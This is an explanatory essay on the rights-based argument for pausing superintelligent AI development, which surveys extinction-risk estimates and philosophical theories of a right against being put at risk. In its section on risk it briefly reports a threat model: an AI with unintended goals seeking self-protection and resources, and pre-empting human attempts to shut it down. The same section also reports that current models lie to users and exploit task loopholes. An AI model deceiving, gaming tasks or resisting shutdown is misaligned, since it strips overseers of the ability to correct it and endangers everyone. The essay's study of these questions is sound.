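# The rights-based case for pausing AI: imposing extinction risk on people who have not consented

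## The argument and the ideas it relies on

The rights-based case for pausing AI is the argument that companies building the most advanced AI systems wrong every living person, because they expose everyone to a risk of death that nobody agreed to bear. It is mainly about superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which several companies are trying to build. The argument is based on the lack of consent, unlike most arguments for slowing AI down, which weigh expected harms against expected benefits.

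*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, by the mathematician Häggström (2025), opens with the case of a passenger riding in a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has started to lift, and the driver asks whether to try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger declines. Häggström then turns to Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 had to decide whether to release the model GPT-5.

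Häggström lists three differences between the two choices. The passenger knows the odds, while nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. The stakes in the taxi are four lives against five minutes, while Altman's are eight billion lives against whatever good the model might do. And the driver asks, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives are at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

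Almost any gamble looks mad when the gain is only five minutes. If one of the passengers were bleeding to death and the hospital were across the canal, taking the 1% risk of jumping it might be a good bet. The driver would still have a duty to ask the passengers first, if there was time and they were able to answer. The rights-based case builds on this duty.

Other critics have made the same complaint more bluntly. During the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private entities play Russian roulette with every human being on earth (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Players of the actual game choose to take part, unlike most of the people Russell was describing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at both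 OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Straits Times, 2026, *‘They’re playing with our lives’*).

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes that no private company, including Anthropic, should ever have the power to put all of humanity at such risk. A footnote adds that ideally no single government or multilateral project would have that power either. Carlsmith still defends taking the job at Anthropic, partly by arguing that other developers would carry on regardless.

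### The argument in steps

None of these critics sets the argument out in full. Its steps follow in order, each with the later sections that discuss objections to it.

1. People have a right that nobody expose them to a serious risk of death without authorisation. See "Whether people have a right not to be put at risk" and "How much risk the right rules out".
2. Building superintelligent AI with present methods exposes everyone to such a risk. See the discussion of risk below.
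3. Nobody has given adequate authorisation. See "Who could consent: each person, a majority or a government".
4. The expected benefits do not take the place of authorisation. See "Whether a favourable gamble can replace consent" and "What sick and poor people can demand".
5. So developers must stop until the risk is low enough or they have authorisation. See "Whether 'someone else will build it' lifts the constraint".
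6. Governments should make them stop. See "From a developer's duty to a pause enforced by governments".

A reader can accept the first five steps and still resist step 6, for instance out of fear of the powers a government would need. Step 6 can also be reached by a different argument. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a work of international law, starts from the right to life in human rights treaties and applies it to the threat from AI.

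In this argument, a pause is a halt to training or deploying AI systems above a stated level of capability until a stated condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes both a level and a condition. It uses the amount of computation in a training run, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), as a stand-in for capability. Its draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a limit the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already exceeds about fourfold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using existing, safe AI applications. The halt would last until developers can build superintelligence without catastrophic risks, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

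Other proposals set different conditions. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in". Requiring both is stricter than step 5, which requires only a low risk or a proper authorisation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that, according to The Straits Times, would suspend AI development until a federal regulator exists. A new regulator would satisfy step 5 only if it then reduced the risk or had the standing to accept it on everyone's behalf.

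### The premise about risk

Step 2 is a factual claim, and many researchers accept it for roughly the reasons Häggström gives. Evolution is unlikely to have produced the highest intelligence possible, and thinking does not seem to require a biological brain, so a machine that could outmanoeuvre humanity is probably possible and may be only years away. Unless its makers give it goals that fit human welfare, it may pursue others, and almost any goal gives a capable system reason to protect itself and acquire resources. Scher and colleagues explain that the makers cannot simply pick the goals, because training adjusts billions of numerical weights and nobody knows how to edit those weights by hand to give the system a particular aim. Current models already lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' efforts. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn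 AI could kill all humans*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making AI systems pursue the goals intended for them, wrote in September 2026 that the company has no plan yet for doing this with superintelligence.

Researchers who reject the premise dispute different steps in the argument for it. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) disputes the idea that AI will improve itself at an accelerating pace. Klainerman argues that today's systems improve particular components under human direction, towards objectives that people supply, and that a self-sustaining process would be a radically different achievement. Similarly, biologists have made many of the parts of a living cell but still cannot assemble one. Others expect people to have chances to intervene, for example by shutting down a dangerous system.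 *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers that a superintelligence would foresee the attempt and take countermeasures first.

Klainerman's doubts count against confident predictions of doom, but step 2 claims much less. Someone who gives self-sustaining improvement a one in five chance, and catastrophe a one in five chance if it happens, is sceptical of both but still arrives at a 4% risk of catastrophe. To reject step 2, a critic has to be almost certain that catastrophe won't happen, and that certainty is hard to reach. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none.

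Still, step 2 is a premise that no theory of rights can establish. If the risk is negligible, the argument fails, however strong the right in step 1. Step 2 also concerns superintelligence and has little bearing on the models now on sale. Hubinger called the danger from current models low.

### What people in the field put the risk at

Insiders call such an estimate their "p(doom)". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, notes that some of them use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. The difference matters a lot for a right against the risk of death, since people might survive a loss of control.

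The broadest evidence is a 2023 survey in which AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. AI Impacts reports in its *FAQ* on the survey that three differently worded questions about such outcomes also produced medians of 5% or, in one case, 10%.

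| Who | When | Estimate | Of what | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 2023 | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation | Scher and colleagues |
| Yoshua Bengio, computer scientist | 2023 | 20% | A catastrophic outcome | Scher and colleagues |
| AI researchers (median) | 2023 | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Kauk |
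| Joe Carlsmith | November 2025 | 10% or more ("double-digit") | Destruction of humanity's entire future | Carlsmith |
| Geoffrey Hinton, computer scientist | August 2026 | 10–20% | "p(doom)" | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% within a decade | AI killing all humans | VandeHei and Allen |

Estimates of the probability of doom vary widely. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put it at 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Amodei's figure is three years old. In January 2026, he dismissed the belief that doom is inevitable as false and self-fulfilling in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026). By September, he was saying "We need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). The two remarks are compatible, and step 2 of the argument does not require doom to be inevitable.

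In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", because nobody has measured anything and there are no past cases to count. Shendruk describes a 2022 forecasting exercise with 169 participants in which the highest group median for the probability of extinction by 2100 was 4.75%. In nearly every group, individual answers ranged from 0% to about 75%. Hinton agrees that all such figures, including Hinton's own, are wild guesses.

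The objection is fair, but it applies to a reassuring estimate of 0.01% as much as to an alarming one of 10%. It also doesn't change what developers believe about the risk of their own work. A driver who thinks a jump has a one in ten chance of killing the passengers, and jumps without asking them, does something wrong even if the estimate was a guess.

### Constraints, consequences and whose lives count

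The right in step 1 is a constraint, meaning a moral rule against treating people in a certain way that holds even when breaking it would do more good. For example, a surgeon may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Philosophers call moral views that include such rules deontological.

Consequentialism is a family of views that hold that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome. A consequentialist taxi driver would jump without asking if the expected gain to everyone affected, including side effects, exceeded the expected loss.

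Anyone who adds up outcomes must also decide whose interests to count. A person-affecting view, as the term is used here, counts only people who already exist. The total view counts all well-being equally, including that of people who may live in the future. Häggström calculates the expected loss from a one in a million chance of extinction both ways. If only living people count, the loss is 8 × 10^9 × 10^-6 = 8,000 lives. Including future people raises it to 10^16 × 10^-6 = 10 billion lives, using Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10^16 humans could still live on Earth.

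Häggström thinks appealing to distant generations is an impractical detour when AI may kill people alive today. The rights-based argument does not need that appeal, because it concerns living people who have not consented to the risk.

### How this differs from the claim that a pause is best

A consequentialist can also favour a pause by arguing that it has the best expected outcome. Carlsmith also makes this kind of argument, saying that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the existential risk of building superintelligence. Carlsmith thinks this is probably true even for an entirely selfish person, who would do better to wait at least a few years while safety research catches up.

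One person can hold both the consequentialist and the rights-based argument, but the two can support different conclusions when the numbers change. Suppose superintelligence had a 5% chance of killing everyone and a 95% chance of adding 40 healthy years to every life, and that the average person now has 40 years left. Building it would give that person an expected loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2 years and an expected gain of 0.95 × 40 = 38. A consequentialist who counted only living people would build it, unless waiting offered a better expected outcome. Bostrom relies on a similar trade-off when he compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under the rights-based constraint, the developer would still need authorisation to impose the risk.

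The consequentialist objection can also apply when the objection about consent does not. If every person on earth agreed, freely and with full information, to a gamble with dreadful odds, nobody could complain that the developers had acted without permission. But the expected harm would be the same as it was without that agreement, so a consequentialist would have the same reason to stop.

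## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

Almost everyone agrees that killing an innocent person violates that person's rights. Step 1 of the argument is the claim that endangering people can also violate their rights, even if they all survive. Proponents need this claim to argue that AI developers are wronging people today, because developers have so far imposed only a risk of extinction, and the extinction may never happen.

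*‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* (Bowen, 2022) describes a woman whose housemate points a gun at her while she sleeps and plays one round of Russian roulette. No bullet fires, and the housemate never plays again. If the woman never finds out, this is a pure risk, meaning one that never turns into harm and that the exposed person never learns of. Bowen thinks everyone should agree that the housemate's act matters morally, but explaining why is harder, because the woman wakes up as well off as she would have been otherwise.

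A laboratory could do the same to everyone. Suppose it secretly trains a system that its own staff believe has a 5% chance of killing every person on earth. The system turns out to be harmless, the staff delete it, and everyone else carries on with their lives without ever hearing about it.

Those people could not sue for negligence, because a negligence claim requires proof of actual harm, however unreasonable the risk. In *Negligence Without Harm*, Adar and Perry (2022) describe this "no harm, no foul" rule as a fundamental tenet of negligence law, but they challenge it. Criminal law is stricter, since a drunk driver who gets home safely has still committed an offence. But the driver may only have broken a useful rule, without wronging the other people on the road.

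### Nozick's problem

Robert Nozick was the first philosopher to discuss the role of risk in theories of moral rights, according to *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights*, a Stockholm University research project description. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), Nozick pictures rights as a boundary around each person, which is crossed by, for example, breaking someone's arm without consent. In Chapter 4, he asks how small a chance of breaking the arm would also cross the boundary, and finds no principled answer.

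One proposal counts an act as a rights violation when the probability of a harm multiplied by its size reaches a fixed threshold. Nozick objects that defenders of natural rights cannot set such a threshold, because they traditionally hold that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. Suppose that dying is as bad as losing $1 million, or 100 million pennies. If the certain loss of one penny violates a right, then so does a one in 100 million chance of death, and a short drive through town could impose a greater risk than that.

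Nozick then considers what people could do about risky acts when there is no agreed line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. They could ban such acts, allow them if the agent compensates anyone who is harmed, or allow them if the agent compensates everyone who bore the risk, harmed or not.

A general ban on putting others at risk would forbid nearly everything, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. It would also restrict people who never hurt anyone. Nozick's example is a driver with epilepsy who might never have an accident.

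Allowing any act as long as its victims are compensated has different faults. Nozick imagines someone announcing that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. You might think $2,000 a fair price for a broken arm and still spend the month afraid. People who escaped attack would have been afraid too, but nobody would pay them. The attacker also keeps the whole gain, because full compensation only leaves the victim no worse off, while a victim who could bargain might have held out for more. Paying everyone who bore a risk would be fairer, but Nozick expects that calculating and making all those payments would be enormously expensive.

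The argument from fear does not apply to the secret laboratory, because nobody knew there was anything to fear. The argument about bargaining still applies, because Nozick thinks the best way to find out what price people would have accepted is to negotiate with them, and the laboratory never tried to negotiate.

### Why nobody can pay for extinction

In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) distinguishes two ways of compensating people for a risk. Under the Direct Payment Rule, whoever imposes the risk pays for it whether or not harm follows, so a one in ten chance of losing $100 calls for a payment of $10. Under the Natural Lottery Rule, they pay only if harm follows, but then they pay for the whole harm. McCarthy argues that a reliable guarantee of this second kind of payment makes up for the risk, because people end up no worse off whether or not harm follows. Another advantage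 of the rule is that nobody needs to know the probability of harm.

The guarantee works badly when the harm is death. In *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, Handfield and Pisciotta describe a hospital visitor, Jones, whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, slightly raising her chance of an incurable cancer. No sum could make up for the cancer if she developed it. But Jones might have agreed beforehand to take the risk for a fee, so the scientists could pay her that fee now. Nozick suggests another way around the problem, which is for the law to award money to victims' estates and for people to sell the right to that money while they are alive to enjoy the proceeds.

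Extinction rules out both the guarantee and the sale. There would be no developer left to pay compensation, no court to order it, and no estate or company to collect it.

The remaining option is to pay people in advance. If each life is valued at $1 million, a 5% risk of death requires paying each person $50,000. For eight billion people, that totals $400 trillion, more than three times the world's annual economic output. A developer might answer that people will be paid in cures and cheaper goods instead of money, but nobody has agreed to that payment either, and the developer would be setting it alone.

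Nozick notes that if an act is permissible only when the agent pays compensation, and nobody could pay it, then the act is in effect forbidden. Societies can handle most risks without either banning them or allowing them freely, by making people pay for the damage they do. They can't do this with a risk of extinction, so it matters much more whether people have a right against the risk itself.

### Risk as a harm in itself

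If risk were a kind of harm, a right against risk would follow easily from the right against harm. *Is Risk a Harm?* (Finkelstein 2003) argues that it is. Finkelstein's example is a plane that takes off with a defective engine and lands safely. The passengers would have preferred not to run that risk, and she thinks that frustrating their preference made them worse off. By the same reasoning, the secret laboratory harmed nearly everyone on earth.

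Bowen replies that people want to avoid risks only because they want to avoid the harms that might follow, and such a desire does not seem to count on its own. Suppose Dan wants snow in the mountains only so that he can go skiing. If it snows but he never goes, the snow has done him no good. Likewise, people want to avoid a 5% risk of death because they want to avoid dying, and the laboratory killed nobody. Finkelstein's view also leaves out infants, who have no preferences about risk.

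Bowen finds the arithmetic implausible too. Suppose an electrocution does 100 units of harm, Ann faces a 50% chance of it and Ben a 25% chance, and both are electrocuted. If the risk is an extra harm in proportion to its probability, Ann suffers 100 + 50 = 150 units and Ben 100 + 25 = 125, although they have the same injuries. Finkelstein answers that the injury absorbs the harm of the risk, so each suffers 100 in total. But then the electrocution itself made Ann worse off by only 50 units and Ben by 75, which Bowen finds no more plausible.

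It is also unclear what the 5% measures. Adler (2003), in *Risk, Death and Harm*, sees no moral basis for regulating risk when risk means a frequency, such as the share of a group who die. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, reports a related argument by the legal philosopher Stephen Perry. If 25% of the workers who breathe a toxin fall ill, that may be because a quarter of them have bodies that react to it. In that case, it was already settled which workers would fall ill, and the 25% reflects what observers do not know about each worker.

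Perry's point applies more strongly to the laboratory. There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate how often they cause harm, and the system may have been harmless from the start. In that case the 5% measured the staff's ignorance, and it is hard to see how that made anyone else's life worse. This looks like the weakest of the proposed grounds for step 1.

### The loss of safe options

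John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, accepts that a risk does no material damage but thinks it can reduce a person's autonomy. In a passage that Bowen quotes, Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying a trap. The trap removes the option of stepping safely where it lies, even for a walker who never goes near it, and someone surrounded by enough traps could not safely go anywhere.

Unlike a trap, which a walker can usually go around, the laboratory's risk was unavoidable. Every plan anyone made that day had a 5% chance of ending in death, so in one sense the laboratory took away every safe option. Bowen objects that this confuses taking away people's options with risking the loss of those options. Everyone survived the experiment and could do whatever they had planned. It is similarly hard to name an option that the sleeping woman lost. Infants and people with late-stage Alzheimer's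 disease are also a problem for this view, because playing Russian roulette with them is clearly wrong even though they have little or no autonomy to reduce.

Oberdiek's idea also does little to distinguish large risks from small ones. As Stockholm University's project description points out, a right to safe options that is equally strong whatever the probability of harm would again forbid almost every action. If the right's strength varies with the probability, Oberdiek ends up measuring risks much as McCarthy does.

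### Living at someone else's discretion

In December 2018 residents of Chandler, Arizona, were slashing the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing there, throwing rocks at them and waving guns, because they feared the trials were making their streets unsafe. Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) open *Dominating Risk Impositions* with this case, and argue that imposing some risks on people is wrong because it is a form of domination. *Imposing Risks* develops a similar idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on freedom. For Pettit, people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does, as with a slave who has a kind master.

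This describes the secret laboratory well, because its staff alone decided whether eight billion people would face a 5% chance of death, and they answered to nobody. The complaint holds even though the system proved harmless, and it applies to infants as well as adults, since both were equally at the laboratory's mercy. Carlsmith makes the same kind of complaint in objecting to private companies having such power.

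But the complaint is mainly about unchecked power. A laboratory that could run the system whenever it liked would dominate everyone even if it never did so, while one that ran the same 5% risk under strict public control might dominate nobody. These results are awkward for a general right against risk. A driver who speeds past a stranger once and then leaves the country has no power over the stranger, yet still seems to have wronged them. Critics of AI developers can accept the point about public control more easily, since they already hold that proper authorisation would lift the constraint.

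### The right as the best explanation

McCarthy's Risk Thesis is the claim that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. McCarthy defends it by arguing that it makes sense of common beliefs. People believe that a scientist may expose someone to radiation in an experiment only if that person agrees. They also believe that potential victims may use proportionate force to stop someone from imposing certain risks, that governments may punish some people for imposing them, and that those who cause harm this way often owe compensation.

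McCarthy argues that rights are not absolute, so the thesis does not forbid almost all action. If you are away on holiday and a neighbour suddenly needs a little of your medicine to stay alive, the neighbour may take it. Doing so infringes your right, and the neighbour owes you compensation afterwards. McCarthy follows the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson in holding that an infringement is permissible when its benefits sufficiently outweigh the burden on the right-holder. The benefits of ordinary driving easily justify the small risks it imposes. Speeding needs a much better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital.

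McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. By that measure, the secret laboratory's 5% risk was as great a burden for someone with 40 years left to live as the certain loss of two years. The laboratory imposed that risk on billions of people who had not agreed to it.

But McCarthy's right also allows developers to impose a risk without consent if the good sufficiently outweighs the burden. They should still ask first unless asking would be unduly onerous, and McCarthy says that asking gets harder as the number of people grows. A developer who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases could appeal to both points. But McCarthy allows that some burdens may be too great for any amount of good to justify, and suggests that exposing someone to high levels of radiation is normally one of them. He does not say whether a 5% chance of death is another.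 His theory therefore supports step 1 but does not settle step 4, on whether benefits can replace authorisation.

Someone could also accept everything the Risk Thesis explains and still ask why people have a right not to be put at risk. Bowen suggests that people have an interest in being safe as well as unharmed, and illustrates this with an image from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A ball at the bottom of a hole and a ball balanced on the tip of a cone may both stay where they are, but only the one on the cone could easily have fallen. Bowen proposes that people have a right that others not put them in the position of the ball on the cone.

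Whether the laboratory put anyone in danger depends on facts its staff didn't have. If a small change in the training data would have produced a lethal system, then everyone could easily have died. If every similar system would also have been harmless, nobody was in danger. Bowen mentions a simpler view, that people's rights depend on the available evidence. The laboratory's evidence pointed to a 5% chance of killing everyone, and on this view that is enough to violate their rights, however the system would have behaved. This view suits AI better, because developers have to decide before anyone knows how close a disaster is.

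### Thomson's doubts

Thomson herself rejects the Risk Thesis. McCarthy reports that she finds it odd to say that a driver infringes a pedestrian's rights by passing with a one in ten million chance of killing them. She also points out that people rarely owe compensation for a risk that did no harm. She rejects a right against high risks only as well, because any line between high and low risks would be vague.

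McCarthy sees no harm in admitting trivial infringements, since very little good is needed to justify them. He also thinks a right against only high risks would miss something important. Suppose Smith wants to get rid of a noxious chemical cheaply. He could tip it into a pond, giving one neighbour a one in 100,000 chance of death, or into a river, giving a million people a one in a million chance each. If only the pond risk counts as high, using the river would infringe nobody's rights, even though the expected number of deaths would be 1 for the river (1,000,000 × 0.000001) and 0.00001 for the pond.

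A 5% chance of death is 5,000 times the risk that counts as high in this example. Step 1 concerns only serious risks, so someone can share all of Thomson's doubts about trivial infringements and still accept it. Her point about compensation is more troublesome. McCarthy answers it with the Natural Lottery Rule, which says that the guarantee itself compensates people who escape harm. Extinction would make the guarantee worthless, so McCarthy would have to say that the laboratory owed everybody money in advance. Handfield and Pisciotta give the same answer for Jones, though it may sound strange.

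### Whether only the harm or the recklessness is wrong

Some people think that we wrong others only by harming them, not by putting them at risk. On this view, the laboratory wronged nobody because nobody died, though it would have wronged everyone if the system had killed them.

If people have a right only against being harmed, then whether a risky act wrongs anyone depends largely on luck. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss *Summers v. Tice*, a court case in which two people negligently fired towards the same man and only one hit him. Both had behaved equally badly, so it seems arbitrary to hold only one responsible. Handfield and Pisciotta admit that this argument partly assumes its conclusion. Extinction raises a further difficulty for the harm-only view, because nobody would be left to complain. A defender of that view can still say that developers should avoid a 5% chance of committing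 the worst wrong in history. This would give the developers a reason to stop, but the people they endangered would have no grievance if all went well.

Others think the wrong lies in the agent's recklessness. Suppose a man fires into a tent, thinking someone may be asleep inside, and the tent turns out to be empty. He is as reckless as Bowen's housemate, but he has wronged nobody. The sleeping woman has a complaint, so recklessness can't be the whole explanation.

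The agent's intentions may still affect how serious the wrong is. McCarthy imagines a man living by a road who faces a one in a million chance of death, either from someone's pleasure drive or from a game of Russian roulette played with a million-chamber gun. Most people would allow the drive and condemn the game. McCarthy suggests that the player intends the danger, while the driver only foresees it. AI developers also foresee the danger without intending it, so Russell's comparison with Russian roulette is a little unfair to them, but they are still imposing a risk that no pleasure driver could justify.

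Whether endangering people infringes a right or is only reckless matters for the later steps of the argument. Rudeness is wrong, but nobody may use force to prevent it. McCarthy thinks force is justified only against people who are impermissibly infringing someone's rights. If endangering people infringes no right, it is harder to explain why a government may stop a developer before anything has gone wrong, or why the consent of the people at risk would matter.

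### Who holds the right

Every living person, including infants and people who have never heard of AI, has the right not to be put at risk. Extinction would also prevent an enormous number of future lives, but the right does not depend on those lives.

The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017). She argues from contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if the people it affects could reasonably reject any principle allowing it. In her view, extinction can be wrong in contractualist terms because of the pain, early death and distress of people who exist. She argues that the end of civilisation would not make it wrong in these terms, and neither would preventing future people from being born, because someone who never exists has no standpoint from which to object.

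Many people will think that this leaves out most of what is bad about extinction. They can add the lost future as a separate reason for caution, but if it is left out of the rights-based argument, that argument doesn't depend on how much merely possible people matter. The right does cover children born while a project is under way, because they will be alive when the developer runs the risk.

### When developers share the risk

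If AI caused human extinction, AI developers and their families would die along with everyone else. That is some evidence that developers are sincere when they say the risk is worth taking. *Imposing Risks* describes exploitation, taking unfair advantage of someone else's vulnerability, as another way that putting people at risk can be wrong. Developers look less like exploiters because they are equally vulnerable themselves.

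The legal scholar Charles Fried makes the best case for treating shared risks more leniently, in a proposal that Nozick discusses. Fried suggests that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. For instance, everyone accepts some danger from other people's driving and in return gets to drive. Nobody is especially disadvantaged, and each person bears risks of a kind they would take for their own purposes.

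Superintelligence does not fit Fried's scheme, because a 5% chance of killing everyone is not a normal risk and the public gets no matching permission to endanger the developers. Nozick observes that people who choose dangerous jobs are paid more for them, whereas AI developers are well paid for work that endangers other people, who receive nothing for the risk. Nozick finds the scheme unfair even for ordinary risks, because children who die from them never get the benefits that adults enjoy in exchange.

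Sharing a risk with other people also does not authorise anyone to impose it on them. A drunk pilot faces the same danger as the passengers, but they can still object that they never agreed to fly with a drunk pilot. If the laboratory had confined the 5% risk to one remote village, the villagers could have complained that it singled them out and that it never asked them. Spreading the risk to everyone, including the laboratory's staff, removes only the first complaint, and eight billion people can then complain that they were never asked.

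## How much risk the right rules out

AI developers never asked the public for permission, but people also impose everyday risks on others without asking. A toaster can start a fire that spreads next door. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, puts the chance that one person's toast kills a neighbour on the order of one in billions. Drivers put strangers at far greater risk every day. If people have a right against every risk of death, however small, then making toast and driving both infringe it. This is the paralysis problem that Nozick faced.

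Even everyday acts carry some risk of global catastrophe. Häggström points out that crossing a street could start a chain of events that ends in one, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start a world war. He guesses that the chance is above 10^-30. Anyone who forbids AI developers to run any risk of catastrophe, however small, must therefore also forbid crossing the street.

McCarthy's solution was to accept that there are trivial infringements and let small benefits justify them. Smith replies that this makes rights too easy to override. Making toast only lets someone eat toast instead of bread, and a right that such a small benefit can override hardly seems to be a right. McCarthy could answer that the same right has much more weight when the risk is 5%. Still, it would be better to find a right against serious risks, one that making toast doesn't infringe.

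### A limit on probability

The simplest way to decide which risks the right rules out is to set a threshold, a probability of harm above which imposing a risk violates the right. If the threshold were one in 500,000, making toast would fall far below it and Russian roulette far above.

As Nozick found, it is hard to justify any particular threshold for how much risk violates a right. A legislature can set a somewhat arbitrary speed limit and change it later. But moral rights are supposed to exist before anyone legislates, so a threshold for them needs an argument, and philosophers have not found one.

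But people can know that a risk is too high without knowing the exact limit, just as they can tell a child from an adult without naming the day childhood ends. The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% is 50,000 times greater than one in a million, so a developer who shares that estimate can't defend the risk by objecting that no exact limit has been set. The objection matters more for a developer who sincerely puts the risk at one in 100,000.

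Smith raises a different problem with a case in which someone puts one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping man. The chance of killing him is one in 600,000, below the threshold, yet the act still seems to violate his rights. A bystander may use force to stop it, and no amount of fun for the shooter could justify it.

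McCarthy would again appeal to the player's intentions, but Smith doubts that they matter so much. Suppose your toaster is broken and someone offers you a slice of toast if you play the 100,000-revolver game on your neighbour. You only want the toast, but playing for it would be hardly any better than playing for the thrill. If Smith is right, AI developers can't defend themselves just by saying they never wanted to endanger anyone. They can still say they expect a much larger benefit than a slice of toast, which step 4 addresses.

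As McCarthy's case of the polluted river showed, a threshold for each person's risk also fails to account for how many people face it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, imagines a soldier in a just war who may not impose more than a 10% risk of death on any innocent person. The soldier could end the war by shooting the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian. He could also end it by destroying one of ten cities, picked at random by a computer, which would kill a million innocent people. The threshold forbids the shooting but allows the bombing, because each innocent person in the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

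Extinction raises the same difficulty. Someone who faces a one in a million chance of dying along with everybody else is in no more danger than someone who faces that chance alone. But across all eight billion people, that chance amounts to the 8,000 expected deaths in Häggström's calculation. To explain why the shared risk is worse, a defender of the threshold needs a second limit, on the total risk to everyone. That is awkward for a theory of individual rights, because no individual bears the total risk or has a complaint about it.

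### Risks that people exchange

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson sets no numerical threshold. He starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and holds that it gives way when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger each other, for example, but they all get to travel. Neighbours likewise expose each other to the risk of toaster fires, and they all get to use toasters. On this view, playing Russian roulette on a sleeping man is wrong at any odds, because he gains nothing from the practice.

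This resembles Fried's idea that people let one another impose normal risks, but it also requires the system to be fair and to benefit each person it endangers. Someone who never drives can reasonably complain about traffic unless it benefits them in other ways, for instance by bringing food and ambulances.

AI developers might say they also belong to such a system. In his 2023 blog post *Should GPT exist?*, Aaronson asks who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to unleash the printing press, electric power and cars. Nobody did, and almost everyone alive is better off because societies let inventors go ahead.

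The strength of this defence depends on how broadly one defines the system. If it includes all technological progress, nearly everyone benefits, and the benefits of vaccines and electric light make a 5% risk of extinction acceptable. If it includes only the race to superintelligence, a few thousand people impose a risk that billions bear. Hansson's test has no rule for choosing between these definitions, but the narrower one seems better, because people can keep the benefits of vaccines without accepting the risk from superintelligence. People also survived the mistakes made with past inventions and could correct them, as when governments required seat belts.

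The test does not rule out superintelligence forever. A project might pass if it gave everyone a share of the gains and a say in the risks, which today's developers do not, and if the risk were low enough for the bargain to be in each person's interest.

### Improbable harms and abnormal harms

Smith thinks the trouble comes from measuring risk only by probability. If a neighbour dies in a fire after someone makes toast, people will ask how that could have happened, and the answer might be that the wiring was faulty or the cook fell asleep. If the neighbour dies in a game of roulette with 100,000 revolvers, there is nothing to explain. The bullet had to be in some chamber, and this one was as normal a place as any other. Nobody demands an explanation when 10, 7, 13, 8, 25 and 19 win the lottery, although the odds against those numbers were enormous.

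On Smith's account, a harm is abnormal to the extent that it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself. Smith makes this more precise by ranking possible worlds (ways things could go) from the most normal, at rank 0, downwards. The abnormality of a harm is the number of ranks between the most normal worlds in which someone performs the act and the most normal worlds in which the act causes the harm. This number is zero for roulette, however many revolvers there are, and high for toast. Smith proposes that people have a right that others not impose on them any harm whose abnormality is below some threshold.

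Nobody can avoid infringing this right by spreading a risk thinly over many people. If it would be normal for someone in a group to be harmed, then it would be normal for at least one particular member to be harmed, and that member's right is infringed.

Smith tentatively suggests that normalcy matters because it tracks responsibility. When making toast leads to a fatal fire, the cook is not fully responsible, because things outside their knowledge and control, such as a gas leak, contributed to the death. The roulette player is fully responsible for a death, whatever the odds.

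If a word processor ended civilisation, we would need a special explanation, whereas the arguments for step 2 would already explain how a superintelligence built with present methods could do so. Developers have warned of this outcome for years, and when the makers of a system expect that it might fail in a known way, the failure looks like one of the normal outcomes of building it. On Smith's account, developers would then violate everyone's rights even if the probability of catastrophe were quite low, so disagreements about p(doom) would matter much less to step 1.

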